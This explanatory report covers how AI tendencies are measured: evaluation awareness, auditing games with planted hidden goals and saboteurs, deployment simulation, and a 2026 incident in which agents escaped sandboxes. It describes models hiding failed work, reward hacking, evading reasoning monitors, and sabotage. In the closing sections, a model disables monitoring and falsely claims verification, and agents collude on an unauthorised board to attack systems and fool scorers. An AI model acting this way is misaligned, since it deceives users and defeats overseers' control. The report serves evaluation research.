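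*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. The overall speed-up rises from about 6% to 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. The 20% figure shows how much selection could matter, but it isn't a new measurement.

Trials like this will get harder to run as fewer people are willing to work without AI. Surveys are one alternative, and METR (2026), which presents a survey about AI tools in use around March 2026, describes them as flawed but useful. Data from everyday use is another. It is plentiful and relatively cheap, but people choose when to use AI, so it is hard to know how they would have done without it.

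### A trial with novices in a laboratory

Developers test whether a model can answer difficult biology questions because they worry that it could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of that worry directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 chosen at random could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

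The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The trial was so inconclusive because far fewer people succeeded than anyone had expected:

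| Completed the three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3% of those without it, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The group with AI also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished,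 so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas many biology benchmarks use questions written by experts in technical language. The models also caused some of the difficulty, as they often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one task. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less.

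The trial ended in August 2025, so its results don't show what later models can do. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as an estimate of the worst case, since people will get better at using AI and developers will build better tools around it. An average over novices is also weak evidence of how much AI would help someone unusually capable and determined.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Hong's trial was too small to rule this out either, so its results don't show that the safeguards were a mistake.

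### How well tests predict real use

Bengio and colleagues call the broader problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". They say that tests often overstate a system's practical usefulness. One study they cite found that an AI agent could write working code, but people still had to do a lot of work on the code's documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Another found that a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well a person and the model would perform together.

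Their review covers evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't include METR's follow-up, which suggests that AI had become more useful to programmers. A test score can also understate risk. Developers can't anticipate every way people will use a model, and Bengio and colleagues note that simple changes of wording, such as putting a harmful request in the past tense, have got past safety training.

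Sometimes a model's behaviour changes while its benchmark scores hardly move. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed similar. The models could still answer the benchmark questions correctly, so their scores did not reveal that they had become more likely to mislead people.

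## Why a measured tendency is harder to check

The reporting test, a propensity evaluation, measures what the model tells the owner of the online shop after its repair to the shop fails. In this test, each of the four conditions that make a capability result checkable either holds less well or doesn't hold at all.

### One report on one failed repair

Suppose the model writes, "The double charge still happens, and I couldn't find the cause." That report is honest, but a model that hides nine failures in ten would sometimes write an honest report too. A tendency is a frequency, so evaluators need many reports to estimate it. A single dishonest report proves only that the model sometimes hides its failures.

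The repair is as easy to check as before, but whether the report counts as dishonest depends on the rubric. Yang and colleagues used a broad definition and found unfaithful claims in 37.24% of reports. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for severe cases in 8,600 real sessions and found that agents misrepresented their success in around 2%. Neither figure is a general rate of dishonest reporting, since each depends on the definition used, though the rubric may not explain the whole difference because the two studies covered different sessions.

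The judge model adds its own errors. Suppose 2% of reports are dishonest, and a judge catches 87% of those but flags 2% of the honest ones. It would flag 3.7% of all reports, and more than half of its flags would be false alarms.

An artificial test was good enough for evaluating the repair, but not the report. If the evaluator tells the model that someone is about to grade its honesty, the model may write a different report from the one it would have given the shop's owner.

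Stronger elicitation makes a capability test more informative, but it can distort a measurement of tendency. Suppose evaluators see no dishonest reports, so they add "the client will cancel our contract unless this is fixed tonight" to the prompt. If the model now hides its failure, the pressure may have created the behaviour they were trying to measure. The result is useful to a developer who wants to know whether any prompt makes the model lie, but it is weak evidence of how often the model will lie to ordinary users.

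### An average over chosen situations

A propensity score is an average of judge scores over a set of situations. Let $D$ be the distribution that the situations $x$ come from, $M(x)$ the reports the model might write in a situation, and $J(x,y)$ the judge's score for report $y$, with 1 for dishonest and 0 for honest. Then

$$R(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(x)}\big[J(x,y)\big]\Big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i, y_i)$$

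The model appears in only one part of the formula. The evaluator chooses $D$ and $J$, and changing either can change the answer while the model stays the same.

In this invented example, two models hide failures at different rates in three kinds of situation:

| What the user says | Model A hides failure | Model B hides failure | Share of test | Share of ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a full account of the work | 1% | 4% | one third | 80% |
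| Asks for a one-line summary | 5% | 6% | one third | 18% |
| Insists that it must be finished tonight | 30% | 10% | one third | 2% |

On the test, model A hides 12% of its failures and model B hides 6.7%. In ordinary use, A hides 2.3% and B hides 4.5%. So B is more honest than A on the test but less honest in ordinary use, even though neither model has changed and the judge has made no mistakes.

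Nobody knows the right-hand column in advance, because people will use a new model in ways nobody has tried. Anthropic learned this from incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations in 2026, and says its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests aimed at these behaviours, including a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no solution within the permitted targets. The new test should catch a repeat of the problem, but a developer can test for a situation only after thinking of it or running into it. In its September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the uncertainty these incidents had created.

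### No dishonest reports in 300 trials

Suppose evaluators run 300 independent trials of the reporting test and every report is honest. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is the rate $p$ at which 300 honest reports in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The evaluators can therefore say that the rate is probably below about 1%. A quick way to estimate this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of trials.

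A limit of 1% still allows many dishonest reports. If the true rate is 0.01%, there is a 97% chance that all 300 trials are clean, yet a million uses would produce about 100 dishonest reports. Evaluators would need about 30,000 clean trials to lower the limit to 0.01%. With the judge described above, they would also have to read around 600 false alarms, and at a true rate of 0.01% there would be only about three real cases.

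The limit also holds only for situations like those in the test. For example, in 1% of real uses the shop's owner might have already told customers that the problem is fixed, and the model might hide its failure in half of those cases. If the test included no such cases, the model could report honestly in every trial, however many were run, and still produce 5,000 dishonest reports in a million real uses.

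In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) partly address the problem of scale with a method developed mostly at Anthropic. A model's output varies from one try to the next, so a prompt that produces a bad answer once in 200 tries will usually look safe if evaluators try it once. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each prompt's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the bad behaviour, and study how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

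Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. For large $n$, the researchers expect a power law:

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

They estimate the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest probabilities in the test and then extrapolate. Suppose one situation in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing a dishonest report, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. Between these two points, $-\ln Q$ falls from 6.91 to 4.61, a factor of 1.5, and the power law predicts the same factor for each further tenfold increase in $n$. One situation in 10,000 would then have at least a 4.6% chance, one in 100,000 a 13% chance, and one in a million a 26% chance. A developer could therefore use a test of a thousand situations, nearly all of which looked safe, to forecast that some user will encounter a situation in which the model lies a quarter of the time.

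Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among as many as 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

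They also tried it on misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under many different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The forecasts of the worst probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. When no prompt in the test had pushed Claude above 50%, the average error was 14 points, against 18 for the simpler forecasting model. Developers most need a forecast in these cases, so the overall average somewhat overstates how useful the method is.

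Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution. They also note that attackers may adapt and that people may find new uses for a model. The method therefore helps with the 100 dishonest reports in a million but not with the 5,000.

Measuring a tendency would also take a lot of computing time for the reporting test. Evaluators can read the probability of a multiple-choice answer directly from the model, but a coding session may take hours, and estimating a 1% chance takes hundreds of sessions. They could save most of that time by stopping a session just before the closing message and repeatedly generating only that message, but this would miss any variation in how the model did the work.

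### When the model recognises the test

The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter suggests a rule of thumb for telling propensity tests from capability tests, which is to ask whether a model would score better if it knew it was being tested. Knowing that a physics question comes from an exam doesn't help a model answer it, but a model that knows someone is watching for dishonesty may well change its report. The rule isn't perfect, because a model trying to look weak could use the same knowledge to deliberately fail the physics exam.

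Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. According to an OpenAI publication covered in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), stronger models are better at noticing inconsistent responses from simulated tools, made-up data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Even simulations based on real conversations can contain such clues. A situation that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so a propensity test can stop being useful even if no model scores near its ceiling.

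Even a model that doesn't suspect a test can give a misleading answer if the question points to the expected one. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter gives the example of a benchmark question from a traveller choosing between an elephant trek and an elephant sanctuary. DeepSeek v3 immediately treated this as an ethical choice. According to the newsletter, almost only animal advocates discuss the two options side by side online, so the model could have completed a familiar pattern. Its answer would then be a poor guide to what it does when animal welfare is a minor detail in a long planning job.

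Researchers have tried to change a model's awareness of being tested and measure the effect on its behaviour. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, describes a 2025 study with OpenAI (Hobbhahn, 2025). Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers removed passages of a model's reasoning that mentioned being tested, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had none. The changes were statistically clear but far from total. Hobbhahn offers several possible explanations, including that deleting the words may leave the awareness in place.

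The AI company Goodfire found a similar effect in 2026. Aranguri, a researcher there, reports that sentences about being tested caused the model Kimi K2.5 to refuse more requests on Fortress, a set of prompts about national security risks. The result comes from an earlier note he wrote with Joseph Bloom, *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, where "verbalized" means written out in the model's reasoning.

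Aranguri's follow-up suggests that evaluators can't simply discard the runs in which a model mentions a test and trust the rest. It measures how likely Kimi K2.5 is to write "The user might be testing" at each point in its reasoning, whether or not it actually writes it. That likelihood was nearly the same in runs that mentioned a test and runs that didn't. Whether a run mentioned a test explained 0.4% of the variation in the measure, while whether its prompt ever led to such a mention explained 24.9%. The absence of a mention in one run is therefore weak evidence that the model thought the situation was real.

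The measure also distinguished Fortress prompts from real conversations. Given one of each, it scored the Fortress prompt higher 79% of the time after a single run, compared with 75% for counting mentions over 100 runs. But Fortress prompts are far more dangerous than most real conversations, so some of that accuracy may come from detecting danger rather than detecting a test.

Montoya, Haskins and Adams show in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that a model can still behave differently in tests when its reasoning no longer mentions testing. They trained models to use a harmless programming convention more often in situations that looked like tests. When they resampled one model's reasoning until their detector found no mention of testing, the model still used the convention 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller replication with another model,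 the gap was 65.3 points.

### Does awareness cause the change in behaviour?

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity directly, which they call steering. Hobbhahn describes a steering experiment from the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card, in which suppressing internal features linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention testing less and misbehave more. One would expect this if the model behaved well because it suspected a test, though he says questions about causality remain.

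Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, show why those questions matter. They found the 5,000 neurons whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and the rest of the reasoning. They then held each neuron at its average level for the other sentences. Before this change, the models mentioned testing in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Afterward, they did so in at most 1.4%.

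In one model, QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, even in runs that wouldn't have mentioned testing anyway. The loss of written mentions of testing explained only 4–10% of that fall. About half came from a more direct effect of the same neurons, which also pushed the model towards refusing. An experimenter who saw only that awareness and refusals had both fallen might wrongly conclude that the drop in awareness caused the entire drop in refusals.

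This makes steering experiments weaker evidence that a model would behave worse in real use. It doesn't contradict the Goodfire result, because adding a sentence about testing can make one model refuse more even if such sentences explain little of the effect of changing thousands of neurons in another.

The direction of the effect isn't fixed either. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in roughly matched cases from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas most discussions assume that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0–83.7% of test runs and in 4.6–23.5% of real ones. OpenAI cites the study, dated 3 November 2026, in the publication that Infobae covers.

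The model's guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised that it was being tested. Runs in which the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Runs in which it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it ignored the warning on purpose. The guesses were not randomly assigned, so some of the difference could come from the situations that prompted them.

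*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern for Qwen3-32B on Fortress. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it inferred that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it inferred that the user was testing its boundaries. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful prompts when there seem to be no real consequences. Evaluators who know that a model recognised their test therefore can't tell whether this made the model look better or worse, so they can't simply adjust its score downwards.

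### Making a test look like real use

The obvious remedy is to make the tests more convincing. Anthropic's Petri is a tool in which one model, the auditor, invents a situation and plays it out with the model under test. Anthropic has revised Petri's scenarios by hand to make models mention testing less often. Hobbhahn worries that any such method might make models' awareness of being tested less visible without making it less common, and Montoya and colleagues' results suggest he is right to worry.

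*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a measure that doesn't depend on what the model under test writes. A judge model reads a test transcript next to a transcript of real use and picks the one it thinks is real. The "realism win rate" is the share of pairs in which it wrongly picks the test. If the judge could only guess, the rate would be 50%.

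Kissane and colleagues applied this to 50 audits of a situation close to the reporting test. The model was told to debug a program without changing the software tests, one of which was impossible to pass. The win rate was 4.6% when the auditor made up the situations from scratch, and 32.8% when the auditor could borrow real system prompts, tool definitions and code.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model under test, did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic version. Perhaps suspecting a test doesn't much affect how often it cheats. But at 32.8%, the judge still picked correctly about two times in three. Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the realistic version, but the margins of error were wide.

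Realistic details don't make an implausible scenario convincing. When the researchers used the borrowed material in a scenario where a model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the material to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise finds that awareness depends on whether the task is plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario is. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that a realistic opening message makes the opening more convincing but not the whole audit.

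One weakness of the measure is that when Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations with each other, the judge tended to pick out the harmful ones as tests. The real situations that evaluators most want to study are therefore the ones that models are most likely to mistake for tests. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test might also behave well in some genuine emergencies, but that would not be a safeguard to rely on.

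The latest system cards suggest that the problem is growing. According to passages of OpenAI's November card quoted on thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Mowshowitz concludes that, without a change of course, future Astra models will always recognize tests. That is a lot to infer from one comparison, but better evasion does make awareness harder to detect by reading a model's reasoning. He also reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* (thezvi) that Google's model is much more aware of tests than its predecessors, though the evidence is mixed on whether this affects its results.

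### Comparing models without knowing the true rate

Evaluators often don't need the true rate. As with capability benchmarks, a test that is equally biased for every model can still rank them or show that a new version is worse. In the card quoted on thezvi, for example, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI can act on that difference without knowing how often any of the three models omits obstacles when working for real users.

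A fair comparison needs the same situations, rubric and judge for every model, and the judge has to make similar errors on each. The models also have to be similarly aware that they are being tested. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes a study by Neo Research that used a version of Anthropic's misalignment test. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on a measure of recognising the test and adjusting to it, GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. If Kimi had looked the safest of the three, that might only have been because it was the best at recognising what the test was for.

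The same doubt applies to OpenAI's comparison because GPT-6.2 Astra is also more aware than its predecessor. If awareness makes a model's reports more honest, the real deterioration is larger than measured. If awareness can make them less honest, as Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest, some of the deterioration may exist only in tests.

Even equal awareness wouldn't guarantee the right ranking. In the invented example above, models A and B swapped ranks when the mix of situations changed. A ranking is safest when one model does better in every kind of situation, because then no mix can reverse it. Evaluators should report results for each kind separately so that readers can check this.

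Relative measurement is most reliable for tracking one model through small changes. If a developer adjusts a system prompt and dishonest reports fall from 12% to 6% on the same situations, most of the test's biases are probably the same before and after. The comparison is less reliable when a change teaches the model about the test. If the developer trains the model on situations like those in the test, its score may improve without its other reports becoming more honest.

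Relative measurement doesn't make rare behaviours much easier to study. Evaluators need about 1,140 reports from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 2% to 4% at the usual 95% confidence level, and about 235,000 from each to detect a doubling from 0.01% to 0.02%. A ranking also can't show whether a model is safe enough to release, since the most honest of five models may still be too dishonest for the job.

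### Behaviour that leaves a trace

Some tendencies leave evidence that doesn't depend on a judge's reading of a message. If a model is told not to change the software tests and changes one anyway, comparing the files before and after will reveal it. According to Infobae, OpenAI's automated audits found models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that were in their way, and tried to leave an isolated environment. System records can show each of these behaviours. Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 has a section, listed on thezvi, on the propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries, where programmers share code. Registry records show whether a package appeared there.

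For these behaviours, evaluators can check a label almost as reliably as a repair, and a single confirmed case proves that the model sometimes behaves that way. But the traces don't make the situations more representative. If a model tampers with tests in 5% of runs that contain an impossible test, evaluators can't apply that figure to ordinary programming until they know how often ordinary programmers set impossible tests.

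Traces are also incomplete. Comparing the test files would miss a model that cheats without changing them, for example by writing code that recognises the test order.

The reporting test falls somewhere in between. If the model reports that all tests pass but the log records two failures, the report is false. If the model leaves out the two failures, the evaluator can use the log to confirm that it received the error messages, which makes ignorance an unlikely explanation. The evaluator still has to judge whether the shop's owner needed to know about the failures.

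## Planted behaviours and deployment records as substitutes for ground truth

A log can show that the model received the error messages, but not how often it would hide a failure from the shop's owner. Researchers have two partial substitutes for knowing that rate. They can plant a tendency in a model and see whether a test detects it, or they can compare a test's predictions with the model's later behaviour in real use.

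### Planting a behaviour and looking for it

A model organism is a model that researchers have given a known behaviour so that they can check tests against it. To check the reporting test, they could train a copy of an honest model to hide one in five failed repairs. A sound test would then score the copy at about 20% and the original near zero.

An auditing game is harder, because the auditors don't know what they are looking for. One team chooses a behaviour, trains a model to have it, usually also trains the model not to admit it, and confirms that the behaviour appears. The auditors then get the model, some tools and a time limit. Afterwards, the organisers compare the auditors' answer with the planted behaviour.

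Anthropic researchers ran a game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high scores in unintended ways, and to conceal that goal. Three of four human teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The same people can't play again once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce.

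An AI agent can play the same auditing game hundreds of times without remembering the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that its investigator agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

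That gain is smaller than it looks. Four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time. If "many" means more than four, then either the copies tended to make the same mistakes or the combining agent sometimes failed to recognise the right answer.

The researchers had also used this game while developing the agent, so the result may not carry over to a new game. Searching the model's training data and examining its internal activity were key to winning, and outside auditors often can't do either.

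### Fifty-six models with secrets

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to find out which auditing tools work on more than one model. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. For each behaviour, they trained one set of models on conversations that demonstrated it and the other on 40,000 invented documents about a model that had it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker method that only showed it good examples or a stronger one that also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

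The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated a model, made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on every model with each set of tools. The table gives the success rates for some of these sets.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A second model that writes many text fragments for the target to continue | 58.0% |
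| A second model that gets the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A second model that writes the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Results from Anthropic's auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
| Changes to the target's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without helping the agent. For example, changes meant to make models more honest also made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

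One of the planted behaviours resembles what the reporting test is meant to detect. Given an impossible programming problem, the model wrote code that returned the answers the tests expected, then presented it as a complete solution. One tool that examines internal activity detected signs of competitive programming, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the behaviour.

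Allowing the agent ten guesses is lenient, because a developer would have to investigate the nine or ten wrong ones. All 56 models also had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Anthropic included benign models when it tested its own pre-release audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code. They trained the saboteurs on real records of how Anthropic staff used Claude, so the auditors had to create situations similar to that work. The two benign versions had no sabotage training.

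Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model from around 700 starting instructions. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, which random guessing would achieve one time in 32. He put the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

Without Bowman, the automated part of the audit would have caught only one of the three. The other two had left clear evidence in individual transcripts, sometimes including a statement of intent to sabotage, but the summary and average scores didn't show it. In a hypothetical set of 2,100 transcripts, if 20 scored 10 for misbehaviour instead of 2, the average would rise by less than 0.1. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

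The game was harder than a real audit in one respect, because even the benign models misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic sells, and the saboteurs would have stood out against those. It was easier in other respects, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide from auditors, and the sabotage spread to some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. They expect models to be much harder to catch if their sabotage looks like honest mistakes or if they behave well whenever they suspect an audit.

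### From planted behaviours to natural ones

Failures in these games are easier to interpret than successes. Missing a planted behaviour shows a gap in what the auditor can detect, but an auditor who finds one might still miss a tendency that emerged during ordinary training.

AuditBench itself gives the best reason for doubt. The same 14 behaviours were planted in every group of models, yet the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% to 22.2% depending on the training. Models trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, were the easiest to audit. Models trained on demonstrations, with the stronger training against confession, were the hardest, and on them no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The most successful tool in the table found the behaviour in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents, so its overall rate of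 58.0% implies only about 31% on models trained on demonstrations.

If changing the training method affects the success rate this much for planted behaviours, the rate may not hold for natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that this kind of narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, which may make planted behaviours easier to find than tendencies that develop more diffusely.

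Even an audit of 2,100 transcripts will probably miss a behaviour that appears in only one in 10,000. Auditors can improve the odds of finding it by choosing situations that provoke it, but only if they can guess what those situations are.

Natural behaviours could be easier or harder to find than planted ones, depending on how well each is concealed. Nobody trains ordinary models to deny that they flatter people, so a natural habit of flattery may be easier to find than a planted one. A model that had learned to hide a goal from its developer could be harder to find than anything in AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention an earlier game in which talking to models wasn't enough to identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests.

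Anthropic's auditing agents also found notable unplanted behaviours in Claude models. This supports the method, because it shows that skill at finding planted behaviours carries over to natural ones to some extent. But nobody knows how many natural behaviours the agents missed, and planted behaviours were meant to provide that number.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a serious hidden tendency, and that its audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit would catch 58% of such tendencies, a clean result lowers the estimate to about 4.5%. If it would catch only 22%, the estimate falls to 8%. Both catch rates come from planted behaviours, and the developer cannot know which is closer to the true rate for its own model.

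People plant only behaviours they have thought of, and better training methods can't remove this limitation. Records of real use don't depend on anyone's imagination in the same way.

### Predicting misbehaviour from real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by OpenAI to forecast how a model will behave after release. The researchers take conversations that people had with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. They look for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, settle on a grading prompt for each kind and use the rate at which it occurs as the forecast. After release, they apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

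In the reporting test, this would mean taking real sessions in which a repair had failed and having the new model write the closing message. The situations would then appear in roughly the same proportions as in real use, so evaluators would not have to guess the mix. The new model would also have fewer clues that it was being tested. Williams and colleagues found that signs of evaluation awareness were about as common in their simulations as in real traffic.

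They studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They measured the error of a forecast as a ratio:

$$\text{error} = \max\left(\frac{\text{predicted rate}}{\text{actual rate}},\ \frac{\text{actual rate}}{\text{predicted rate}}\right)$$

An error of 2 means that the forecast was twice or half the true rate.

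In 92% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether a type of forbidden content would become more or less common, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Across all 20 kinds of behaviour, including misaligned actions such as deceiving users about tool use, it was right 84% of the time. But these figures count only behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and a developer can't know which those are until after release.

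The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. In 11 of 20 categories, the method's forecasts for GPT-5.4 beat the assumption that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, but its average score was no better. Across several releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation probably arises because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, which the no-change assumption also captures.

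The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Any difference from its real rate then had to come from the simulation, for example from tools that didn't work as they do in ChatGPT. Flaws in the simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask for next year.

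The comparison with real use can also miss grading errors, because the same language models act as graders for both the forecast and the "actual" rate. If a grader misses a certain kind of lie before release, it will miss it afterwards too, and the two figures can still agree. Deployment records therefore help researchers choose situations to test, but not judge whether a report was honest. Model organisms help with that judgement because the researchers know which tendency they planted.

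OpenAI acknowledges that companies usually can't share users' private conversations with outside evaluators. Williams and colleagues repeated their method with WildChat, a public collection of chats, and found that the predictions were weaker but still informative.

In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. It also predicted that, in ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent finished work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI did not correct for testing many behaviours at once, so some of the changes it listed may be due to chance.

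OpenAI also simulated Sol's work as a coding agent inside the company, using a model to imitate real tools' responses. The simulated sessions had a realism win rate of 42%, not far below the 50% expected if a judge were guessing. Sol took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring or deleting data without permission, more often than its predecessor did. Monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size. In one case, Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it had not. Sol therefore looked better than its predecessor on one measure in ordinary chat but worse on another in long coding jobs.

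### What the Hugging Face incident revealed

OpenAI had published that system card by late June 2026. In July, some of its agents, which had weaker safeguards than its products, were working on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. They escaped their isolated environments and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

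METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined mainly to learn how the exercises were scored, so that they could fool the scorer.

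OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns behind this behaviour. The agents cheated to get better scores, kept trying when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals.

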